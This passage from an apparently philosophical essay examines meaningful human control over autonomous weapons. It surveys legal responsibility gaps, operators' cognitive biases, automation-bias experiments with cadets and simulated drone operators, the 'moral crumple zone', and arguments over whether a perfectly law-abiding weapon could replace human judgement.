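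In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses both Ukrainian cases to argue that a law built on individual intent no longer works. He asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Once a drone is out of contact, people can be held responsible only for what they did before the launch, when nobody had seen the target. Afterwards it may be impossible to establish what the drone detected. He therefore thinks a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

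He is right about the law's general weakness, but Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of it. By Kramer's account, the operators chose the petrol station itself, not just a category of target. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, and intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime too. Local officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks, and also at military recruitment centres. If this station served only ordinary motorists, the people who entered its location into the drone knew enough to be guilty, even though the machine was going to pick the tank. They may not have intended anyone to die, but deaths are a foreseeable result of sending explosives to a petrol station in a city.

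Identifying the operators and bringing them before a court would still be difficult, but this gap in enforcement exists with any weapon Russia fires. A pilot with a camera might also have noticed the people by the wall and turned the drone away. The operators gave up this chance when they sent a drone without a radio link, and they can be blamed for that as well.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying of the area chosen for the test near Chasiv Yar, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If the only people there were enemy soldiers who were still fighting, the attack broke no rule of distinction and there is nothing for anyone to be guilty of. If a medic or a farmer had been among them, whoever launched the drones could not have blamed the software for choosing badly, because he knew that it would kill everything. Users of crude weapons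 have little excuse when they kill the wrong people. The strict responsibility gap is more likely to appear when a discriminating weapon mistakenly attacks a wedding, for example, after its users had good reason to trust it.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. Both would help. A state can owe the families compensation even if no one proves what a particular officer was thinking. Company liability would have to be defined carefully, since Nvidia says the minicomputer is a consumer product that it does not sell in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. Whoever trained the drone to find propane tanks is a much better candidate for liability than Nvidia.

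These proposals count against premise 3 as it stands, since states and companies are not conscious agents. But both can act on a ruling only through people who understand it. Miller similarly argues that a company's actions consist of what its members do, whereas a robot has no members. Premise 3 is therefore easier to defend if it is reworded to require that responsibility for breaking a rule reach people who can understand the rule, individually or together, whether or not they were the ones who fired.

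Money and rulings may still not give the families all that they are owed. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. On her view, being responsible means answering to other people and regarding everyone affected by the use of force as human, not as a data point. She complains that work on "responsible AI" has turned this into a list of legal and technical requirements for systems. A weapon could meet all of these requirements without anyone having thought about the people at the petrol station.

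The Latin origin of the word doesn't establish what responsibility is today, and a list of requirements may save more lives than a sense of obligation. But Schwarz identifies something that compensation doesn't give the families, an explanation of why someone thought a petrol station was worth attacking. Only a person who made or shared that judgment can give it. The officer at her screen could do so for the people in her buildings, though she may have little to tell if she had only twenty seconds for each one.

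## Whether real operators fit the description

The officer in the hypothetical strike has mostly been calm and competent, but with too little time. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons usually imagine an even better soldier, who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he has decided to do. Heller thinks nobody like this has ever fought in a war.

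Heller takes one of his examples from Human Rights Watch. Two children are playing with realistic toy guns near a soldier, and their mother looks frightened. Human Rights Watch holds that a human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but that a machine could not. Heller replies by imagining a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die. He comes across the family in the middle of a noisy battle, and the boys are fifteen. This soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire before thinking.

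### What research shows about soldiers

Psychologists whom Heller cites believe that people make almost 95 per cent of their decisions by fast, intuitive thinking, and the rest by slow deliberation. Intuition saves time but leads to systematic errors. In one experiment, American military cadets saw a man's face and then glimpsed someone holding a gun or a tool. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. In another, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands.

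Exhausted and frightened operators fit the description even less well. Among Norwegian cadets who had gone without sleep for a very long time, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. Simulated combat with little sleep and in extreme weather impaired the attention, memory and reasoning of experienced US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would have.

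The officer at her screen is in a quiet room, so some of this doesn't apply to her. She is more exposed to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of civilians. They had assumed it was a Taliban base and took its arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones. But arches are common in the region, so they didn't show that the hospital was a Taliban base.

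Heller doubts that better training would help. Teaching people about their biases has little consistent effect, and the techniques that do help, such as considering the opposite of what one is about to decide, take time that soldiers in combat don't have. He concludes that meaningful human control would put a flawed decision-maker in charge at the worst possible moment. He prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can do the job at least as well as human soldiers before the battle, when they are rested and have time to think.

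Certification still depends on people who understand the law and apply it deliberately. Heller moves the conscious, rule-following human to an earlier point, much as the tracing condition does, so he rejects less of the agency assumption than his title suggests. Extra time also does not cure every bias. The attack on the hospital began with a mistaken belief, and a planning team can hold such a belief for weeks.

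### A flawed human and an ideal machine

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that, as far as they know, no criticism of autonomous weapons depends on people in war being good, or even mostly good. They care that a human who kills can understand what killing means. A soldier who fires into an area without knowing whom he will hit still knows what it is for someone to die there.

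They also accuse Heller of judging humans by how they have performed but machines by how they are expected to perform. He cites a company's own claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy to show how well machines recognise objects. To show that they could tell real guns from fake ones, he relies on a promotional video for a scanner designed for places like shopping malls and hotels, but neither source is evidence of how machines would perform on a battlefield.

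Schwarz and Renic are wrong that critics never rely on how well humans perform. Heller quotes Sparrow, who credits people with a "tremendously sophisticated and powerful capacity" to interpret what others are doing, and Human Rights Watch makes a similar claim about the mother and her children. Heller's evidence answers both claims well, at least for frightened soldiers in a hurry. It doesn't affect the argument that the killer must understand death, because even an exhausted soldier with poor judgment understands it. Heller has therefore weakened the case for the human as a fail-safe but not the case for the human as a moral agent, two roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish.

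Schwarz and Renic refute Heller's inference that machines will do better because humans do badly. Only tests of the machines under the same conditions could show that they do better. Some of Schwarz and Renic's technical evidence is outdated, such as their claim that AI is valuable mainly for narrow tasks in closed environments, which is no longer true of the leading models. But a model that can reason about almost any subject may still fail to recognise a surrendering soldier through smoke.

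### Three limits on the person at the screen

Even a rested, well-meaning operator may be unable to make a moral decision if the system gives her no opportunity to make one. Schwarz's earlier post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, described three limits on what such an operator can do.

The cognitive limit arises because deliberation is tiring, so people save it for what is new or important and handle everything else automatically. When they reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and overlook missing evidence. The faster and more independent the machine, the more its operator relies on this kind of reasoning. Experience with a system can help, because people learn where it goes wrong and when to stop and think. Schwarz fears that operators of AI systems may never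 learn this, because they can't form an accurate idea of how the system works.

The epistemic limit concerns what the operator can know. Software can only use what someone has turned into data. A chair or a cat is easier to label than a friendship or a grudge between two families, and whatever has no label doesn't affect the recommendation. If nobody has entered the pumping station into the officer's system, nothing on her screen will show that it is missing. To judge a recommendation, she would need to know what data went into it, where the data came from and how the system used them. Schwarz points to the stock market crash of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes and it took years to establish what had happened.

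The temporal limit arises because armies buy such systems for their speed, and a person who stops to think gives up some of it. Defensive guns such as the Phalanx detect, assess and engage a target within seconds. Schwarz adds that predicting threats creates a sense of urgency, because each prediction seems to call for action before it is too late. If software gives the officer a time by which the trucks will have left the weapons store, it makes waiting look like a decision to let them go.

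These limits reinforce one another. An officer with little time relies more on automatic reasoning, which makes her less likely to ask what the data leave out. But some limits are easier to change than others. An army can slow the process down or add a map of the water supply, but it can't change how the human brain works. Schwarz doubts that people can keep enough control for a morally meaningful decision. How far she is right depends partly on how people behave when they work with such systems, which researchers have begun to measure.

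### When the machine disagrees

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Michael Horowitz, who helped to define meaningful human control in 2015, and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to study it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

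Participants first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wings, wing tips and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which might be wrong, and could keep or change their answer. According to the instructions, some advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others were still being tested.

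In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice, the team estimated that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public would follow it, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, whereas testing made little difference to the public.

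Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret. The number of rounds in their table is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with a person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

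Heller argues that training may be unable to rid people of their complacency about machines, and the cadets are some evidence against this. But they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and they were already better at recognising aircraft. The team allowed for the difference in skill but could not show that training at West Point explained the result.

A second experiment is less reassuring. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people act as drone operators, after reminding them that their mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed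 with their answer at random, but they did not know its responses were random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

The participants at first identified the target correctly 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Those who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies, so the participants weren't indifferent to what they were doing.

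These people were not obviously foolish. They were unsure of their own memory and knew nothing about the robot's record, and a second opinion usually deserves some weight. But the officer is in the same position if nobody tells her afterwards who was in the buildings. She could use poor software for a year and have no reason to trust it less.

The two experiments counted different things, so 62 per cent and 8 per cent aren't directly comparable. The most important difference between them is probably the task. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide to check whether the advice was right, whereas the drone operators had nothing left to check. An officer who can open a second photograph is more like the cadets, and one who has only a confidence score is more like the drone operators.

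Better software may even make the checking worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which both Heller and Kahn's team cite, found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the software has been right 500 times in a row, checking it again understandably feels like a waste of time, because the check will almost always find nothing wrong.

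Distrusting software can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Heller, the ship's combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew ignored this reading and treated the plane as an attacker. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that the system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner. On either account, the humans made the final decision and overrode a machine that was right. An army that only warned its officers against trusting software would make this kind of mistake more likely.

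Advice can change moral judgments as well as factual ones. In a field study by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), *Robots in the moral loop*, robots advised cadets on moral decisions. Some cadets changed their minds after one recommendation. Most of these cadets changed again after a second recommendation to prioritize protecting civilians, often back to their original choice. The cadets gave reasons for their choices, such as the likely outcome or a duty to protect people. An officer's ability to justify a strike is therefore weak evidence that she would have made the same decision without the advice.

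### Feeling responsible

Working with a machine may also affect how responsible people feel. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. As drone pilots in a simulation, they decided whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with advice from an AI. They had 15 seconds to decide in some rounds and 4 in others. After each decision they rated their responsibility for it from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

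The average rating was 75.22 without AI and 69.11 with it, and 73.26 with 15 seconds and 70.82 with 4. Both differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and the participants still felt largely responsible. Feeling less responsible doesn't make anyone less responsible, but it matters because people who think a decision is partly someone else's may take less care over it.

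The participants' decisions are more encouraging. They attacked in 95.8 per cent of the scenarios in which an attack was clearly justified, and in only 1.8 per cent of those in which it was clearly wrong. In the hard cases, where an attack would remove enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, they attacked 60 per cent of the time. This is roughly the pattern that reasons-responsiveness requires, and it held even though half the decisions had a four-second limit. But the experimenters had already put the relevant facts on the screen, so participants didn't have to discover for themselves, for example, that there was a pumping station.

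In a later preprint with a similar design, *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers received AI advice that was sometimes obviously wrong. The AI made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. However, in an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft that Salatino's team describes, people who assigned unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

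According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, the researchers chose the hard cases by asking five expert officers whether they would attack. In the 15 scenarios the researchers kept, the experts chose to attack only 20 per cent of the time. If Salatino's team used the same scenarios, its participants, whose average age was 26, were three times as willing to attack as the experts, which would mean that experience mattered more than anything the AI did.

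Soldiers also work under orders, which can weaken their sense of agency, the feeling that they start and control their own actions. Researchers often measure this feeling indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, because people who feel in control tend to judge the interval shorter. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, civilians gave longer estimates when they acted under orders than when they chose freely. Junior cadets gave long estimates in both conditions, which suggests that their sense of agency was weak even when they chose freely. The researchers found no link with personality and think the military environment is the more likely cause.

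*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even to help someone. This is a problem for a form of control that depends on the officer's power to refuse. But the study measured the sense of agency through estimates of time intervals, which, like Libet's clock readings, are very different from considered judgments. A cadet may misjudge an interval and still know that she refused and why.

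The Australian Army Research Centre describes two longer-term worries. Soldiers who can blame a machine when things go wrong may take less care to prevent it. They may also get worse at moral decisions if machines spare them from making any, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. The experiments so far can't show whether this happens, because most last about an hour and the skill would fade over years.

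### Feeling in control

Asking operators whether they feel in control might mislead armies. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what 24 drivers felt with what they did in a simulator. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and had to overtake slower traffic on a country road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour. In one mode, driver and automation steered together through forces on the wheel. In the other, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. In every automated trial, the system failed without warning and headed for a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene.

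Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Complacency could explain this, since drivers who feel in control may pay less attention. But when drivers shared the steering, they reported more control and also reacted faster, which complacency would not predict. Another possibility is that drivers who react late have to make larger corrections, which feel more like control than the small, early corrections that are better for the motorcyclist.

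The drivers also felt that the car understood them better when its steering clashed less with theirs, although it was only following a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand. George and colleagues regard their findings as preliminary because they tested few drivers, all from one university's student and research community. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat confidence as evidence of control. An officer might likewise feel more in control on the night she cancels a strike at the last second than on the nights she quietly removes bad targets from the list.

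### The moral crumple zone

Drivers of partly automated cars have less to do but remain legally responsible. George and colleagues point out that people whose only task is to watch tend to lose concentration, and that some companies advertise their cars as capable of "autonomous driving" while relying on drivers to step in. When such a car crashes, the driver is easy to blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human closest to the accident may take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

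A real operator could easily fall short of this description. Schwarz and Renic quote a report on the Pentagon's Project Maven in which a human could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a rhythm of "Accept, Accept, Accept". Suppose the software confuses flour lorries with ammunition trucks, and an operator accepts a bakery as a target. The log will record who accepted it, but may not record who decided that 45 seconds was enough or who knew about the flaw in the software.

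A moral crumple zone is in one way the opposite of a responsibility gap, because someone is held responsible for harm when they should not be, or when others should share the responsibility. An army worried about gaps may be tempted to close them by putting a person at the end of the process, so that the log always includes the name of someone to hold responsible. This would satisfy a rule that only required a human to approve every strike.

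People can also use the term to excuse too much. If the officer had ten minutes to look at a second photograph and didn't, she is at least partly to blame, however much software was involved. To tell the two cases apart, an inquiry would have to establish what she could realistically have found out and whether she could have stopped the strike without being punished for the delay.

### Time, information and training

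These experiments refute the belief that armies can secure meaningful human control just by adding a person, and they give some idea of what else is needed. They don't refute the agency assumption, which never implied that anyone with a screen and a veto is the right kind of human.

The officer needs evidence that doesn't come from the software she is checking, such as a photograph she can examine herself. She needs to know how often the software has been wrong, and about what. The cadets' response to thoroughly tested advisers suggests that people can use such information, but she will have it only if someone investigates strikes afterwards and tells her the results. She needs to practise with software that fails, and to practise refusing to go along with it. She also needs enough time, and how much is enough depends on the case. Four seconds was enough for Salatino's participants when the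 facts were plain, but 45 seconds may be far too short to find out who buys flour from the bakery.

An army could test whether it has met these demands by adding bakeries and clinics, labelled as weapons stores, to the target lists in an exercise and counting how many its officers reject at different speeds. The lists should also include real weapons stores, so that officers can't pass by rejecting everything. If officers approve nearly all the mislabelled sites at 80 targets an hour but catch them at ten, that suggests the faster pace is the problem. If they approve them at any pace, these officers can't do what the assumption requires, and someone else will have to exercise control before the list reaches them.

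Some evidence suggests that real operators do not fit the description. In a study Heller describes, trained naval officers monitored incoming aircraft in six realistic 18-minute scenarios and judged how threatening each aircraft was. They gave too much weight to information that fitted their conclusions and ignored how reliable their sources were. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

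## Whether a machine that obeyed every rule would do as well

If real officers misjudge threats and give in to bad advice, an army may want to replace them. Suppose engineers build a weapon that follows the law of war better than any soldier. It never tires, it can tell flour lorries from an ammunition convoy, and it never carries out a strike that a careful military lawyer would reject. An army that replaced the officer at her screen with this weapon could expect to kill fewer civilians.

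Nobody has built a weapon that obeys every rule, but imagining one lets us set aside the practical objections to autonomous weapons and consider the others. If it would do everything a good officer is there to do, then "human" in "meaningful human control" is shorthand for certain abilities, and a machine with those abilities could take the officer's place. Otherwise, "human" means something more than those abilities.

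### The man holding up his trousers

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He wrote that he had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The law of war would have allowed the shot, because soldiers may attack enemy combatants even when they are bathing or smoking, and a weapon that complied perfectly with the law would have fired.

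In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) take this story from the philosopher Michael Walzer and use it to argue against autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the law better than people do. The law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but it never obliges anyone to attack. A soldier can spare a lawful target, and so can any of the soldier's superiors. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target. They quote Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who worried about losing the moments when a soldier thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful".

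They also connect this choice with human dignity. A soldier who can refuse to fire is more than a part in a machine, and his target can hope that he will refuse. They argue that neither the person who sends an autonomous weapon nor the person it attacks can reasonably believe that a different outcome is still possible. They would value the soldier's choice even if he held his fire on a whim rather than out of compassion.

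Shany and Shereshevsky admit that existing law gives this argument only modest support. No rule in the law of war explicitly requires human control. One could appeal to the Martens clause, a treaty passage more than a century old that refers to "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies. But in 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly used general principles to derive a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and important states and commentators largely rejected it. Shany and Shereshevsky find human rights law more promising. The UN Human Rights Committee has warned that weapons without compassion and judgment raise difficult questions about the right to life, although it did not answer them.

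### Mercy and atrocity

Heller objects that anyone who counts the soldiers who show compassion must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. The freedom that let Orwell spare the man in the trench has also let other soldiers massacre villagers, and a perfectly compliant weapon lacks that freedom. Shany and Shereshevsky say that their case rests on choice, not kind feelings, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a massacre is also a choice. Villagers who hear soldiers at the door might be very glad to know that a ban on killing civilians had already determined the outcome.

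An open outcome is also probably not valuable in itself. Engineers could add a random number generator that made the weapon spare one lawful target in ten. Its targets could then hope, and nobody could predict who would live, but this would hardly restore anyone's dignity. Orwell's restraint in his story seems valuable because he saw something about the man and held his fire because of it. If so, the argument needs compassion after all, or at least an ability to respond to reasons that the law leaves out.

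Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that held back as people do would weaken their case. They saw few signs that any state planned to build one, and they add that its restraint would still be scripted. That description fits a weapon with a list of exceptions, such as men in baths, better than it fits the leading models of late 2026, which can pick out a detail that nobody listed and explain why it might be a reason not to fire. An army might not want a weapon that did this, but armies don't always want it from soldiers either. A private who ignores a lawful order to fire may face a court martial. States and commanders therefore have the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky describe more securely than ordinary soldiers do.

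Their argument also applies to artillery, which they don't discuss. Gunners who shell a trench from ten kilometres away can't see the people in it, and they can't call a shell back. If a target must be able to hope for mercy until the last moment, artillery fails that requirement as badly as the perfectly compliant weapon. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, ask whether the usual objections to autonomous weapons apply equally to long-distance weapons that humans guide, and they propose an objection that they think does not. On their account, human combatants have a kind of "martial contract" with one another, which an army breaches when it sends a machine to kill.

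If artillery respects this contract because a human chose to fire the shells, an autonomous weapon would seem to respect it too, because a human chose to send it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that the strongest version of the claim that such weapons disrespect their targets holds only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which a commander kills, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow thinks even this weaker basis justifies a ban. He may be right, since people care deeply about conventions such as how to treat the dead, but conventions can change as people get used to a weapon.

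Shany and Shereshevsky require only that a person be formally able to say no, so they don't extend their objection about dignity to software that recommends targets, even if its users usually defer to it. The officer at her screen could easily meet this requirement while accepting 80 targets an hour, because she could still refuse any of them. Their view therefore has the odd implication that she protects people's dignity even when she has barely opened their files.

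Shany and Shereshevsky's best point is their fear of escalation. The reluctance and limited attention of thousands of soldiers restrain war, though nobody planned it, and an army that replaced those soldiers with perfectly compliant weapons would lose that restraint. A government could deliberately limit how many people the weapons may attack, but only if it wanted to. Shany and Shereshevsky accept, however, that autonomous weapons might be justified without human control if they dramatically reduced suffering.

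### Who decides what compliance is

A weapon could comply perfectly with the law only if every legal question had a correct answer, and some may not. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, cites a remark by the legal scholar Adil Haque that disagreements about proportionality are about substance, not the meaning of words. One weapon might destroy the store beside the pumping station and another might not, and each would comply with the law on a reading that reasonable lawyers defend. Somebody would have to choose a reading before engineers could build the perfect weapon.

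Kalpouzos calls the elevation in his title double because military technology raises its users above both their enemies and their own failings. He thinks lawyers contribute to this when they treat a weapon's legality as an engineering problem and wait to see whether the code will be good enough. He argues that it never will be, and illustrates why with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which an empire's mapmakers produce a map as large as the empire, matching it at every point. Later generations find the map useless and leave it to decay in the desert.

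John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Joseph Weizenbaum, also a computer scientist, called the question "a monstrous obscenity". Kalpouzos sides with Weizenbaum. He also agrees with Dreyfus that a machine could find the right things significant only if it had a body, needs and a cultural background much like ours. He thinks neural networks have the same problem as older programs because they only mimic thinking.

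Kalpouzos's prediction that AI could never get beyond mechanical tasks now looks wrong. Today's models have learned from text much of what judges know, without anyone having to state it explicitly. Even if this is mimicry, it achieves much of what he thought only situated human judgement could.

He is more convincing about who should be responsible for the law's meaning. On his view, people have to look after and interpret the rules that govern their violence, especially when those who apply those rules risk their own lives. Colleagues can challenge an officer who misreads the rule on proportionality, but if an army puts a single reading into ten thousand weapons, fewer people will have occasion to question it, even if the reading is a good one.

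This argument supports keeping people in charge of what the rules mean, which they could do from a defence ministry or a parliament. It does not require a person at every strike. Kalpouzos has little faith in keeping humans "in the loop" because, he writes, they become the killer robots themselves as they rely more on AI.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted objections that no improvement in technology could remove. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the first of them in a blog post, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

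1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify it.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise, Purves and colleagues rely partly on McDowell, who argued that however carefully people draw up a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Danaher instead attacks the first premise, arguing that engineers can train a machine on sample cases and let it work out its own principles, so nobody needs a complete list. This was mainly a possibility in 2015, but it is now the ordinary way to build a language model. The first premise therefore looks false, though that doesn't settle whether what such a machine does is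 moral judgement.

In their second objection, Purves and colleagues grant that an autonomous weapon may decide as well as a person does. A man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members might enlist when his country fights a just war against an army drawn from that group. He might kill only lawful targets, in lawful ways, and enjoy it. A sociopath might also keep every rule but feel nothing about the people he kills. Purves and colleagues think there is something wrong with sending either man to war, although neither breaks the law. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it, too, would kill without being moved by the reasons that make killing permissible.

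Most people probably share some of this unease, but part of it comes from what such men might do next. The racist may stop following the rules when nobody is watching, and the sociopath will feel no reluctance to break them. A perfectly compliant weapon, by definition, never breaks them. If we were sure that a soldier's motives would never affect whom he kills, it would be harder to say why they matter to anyone except him.

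Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and confused in battle and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that cannot act for moral reasons but picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would hit 15 more wrong targets than the machine. People who live nearby would surely prefer the machine, and the soldier's good intentions would be little comfort to them. A few might still feel that a machine had wronged them in a way that a mistaken soldier would not, but they are unlikely to feel this strongly enough to accept four times the risk.

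Purves and colleagues claim only that there is always a strong reason against using a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons, and they accept that a large enough improvement could outweigh it. They acknowledge that even this claim has a strange consequence. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. A clever landmine that recognised children and didn't explode under them would be choosing whom to kill, but not for the right reasons, so the objection applies only to the clever mine. They reply that the clever mine could still be better overall because of the lives it saved. This is sensible, but it suggests that the missing reasons matter very little compared with a child's life.

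Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, uses the argument in favour of autonomous weapons. Real soldiers usually act for the right reasons but sometimes out of hatred or revenge, so he would prefer a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons. He thinks only ideal soldiers would be better than the weapon in this respect, and that saving lives could count in the weapon's favour even against them. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument of Purves and colleagues unsound.

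One could also reply that the only reasons behind a weapon's attack are those of the person who uses it, as with an archer and an arrow. Young considers the same idea and denies that it gives an army any reason to prefer human troops, even ideal ones. The reply is a better defence of a weapon sent against a single known target than of one that picks its own targets. In the second case, the commander has a reason for launching the weapon but may have none for killing the particular person it kills. However, she has the same kind of general reason when she orders troops to hold a bridge against whoever comes.

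There are good reasons to doubt that a perfectly compliant weapon would bring the benefits its supporters expect. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to the UK Parliament, warns that a machine that made each attack more lawful might also make wars more frequent or quicker to escalate. He adds that if people use human conduct as the benchmark and that conduct declines, they will tolerate worse machines. An essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy rather than rogue soldiers, so better generals might save more civilians than better weapons. These objections are predictions about outcomes, so they don't show that a human motive matters for its own sake.

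Enemark's remaining point is that soldiers have sometimes done right by breaking a rule or disobeying an order, which a weapon that kept every rule could never do. An army might reasonably accept this loss, because soldiers also break good rules in the sincere belief that they are doing right. But proportionality permits some civilian deaths, so a perfectly compliant weapon could still cause many deaths that a decent person would have refused to cause.

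### Moral agents without minds

Premise 4 of the agency assumption says that machines are not agents who can follow rules and be held responsible. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders seemed to deny this in 2004, when they defended "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent is morally accountable for an action that causes moral good or evil if it is the source of that action. To be morally responsible, it must also have the right intentional states. People could then hold a weapon that bombed a hospital accountable in this sense, judging it a bad agent and correcting it, without supposing that it had a mind or deserved blame.

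Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, replies that moral agency cannot be separated from responsibility, because to identify someone as a moral agent is already to treat them as a proper target of praise and blame. Floridi and Sanders count a program as autonomous if it can change its state without a direct prompt, but she points out that a tornado also operates without human help. Their definition does little to weaken premise 4 in any case, because the premise concerns agents who can answer for breaking a rule, which takes much more than being the source of some harm.

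Véliz's own argument would establish premise 4 if it worked. Her moral zombies resemble the officer's zombie twin, who behaves like a person but feels nothing, and she thinks algorithms are partial moral zombies. She holds that an agent must care about something to act for a moral reason, and that caring requires sentience, meaning at least the capacity for pleasure and pain. A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping has no experience of aching arms. She writes that the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot and not a reason. She adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good arguments and that a killer robot cannot think about the consequences of its actions and become a pacifist.

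Some of Véliz's argument was truer in 2021 than it is now. Users can now change what a model does by giving it reasons, and models decline tasks that they classify as harmful. The programs she had in mind, such as one that finds poor people for a worthless college to advertise to, could not respond to reasons or refuse a task. She could reply that a model that declines a task still doesn't care about anyone. That may be true, but her argument would then depend entirely on feeling, and the examples about persuasion would no longer support it.

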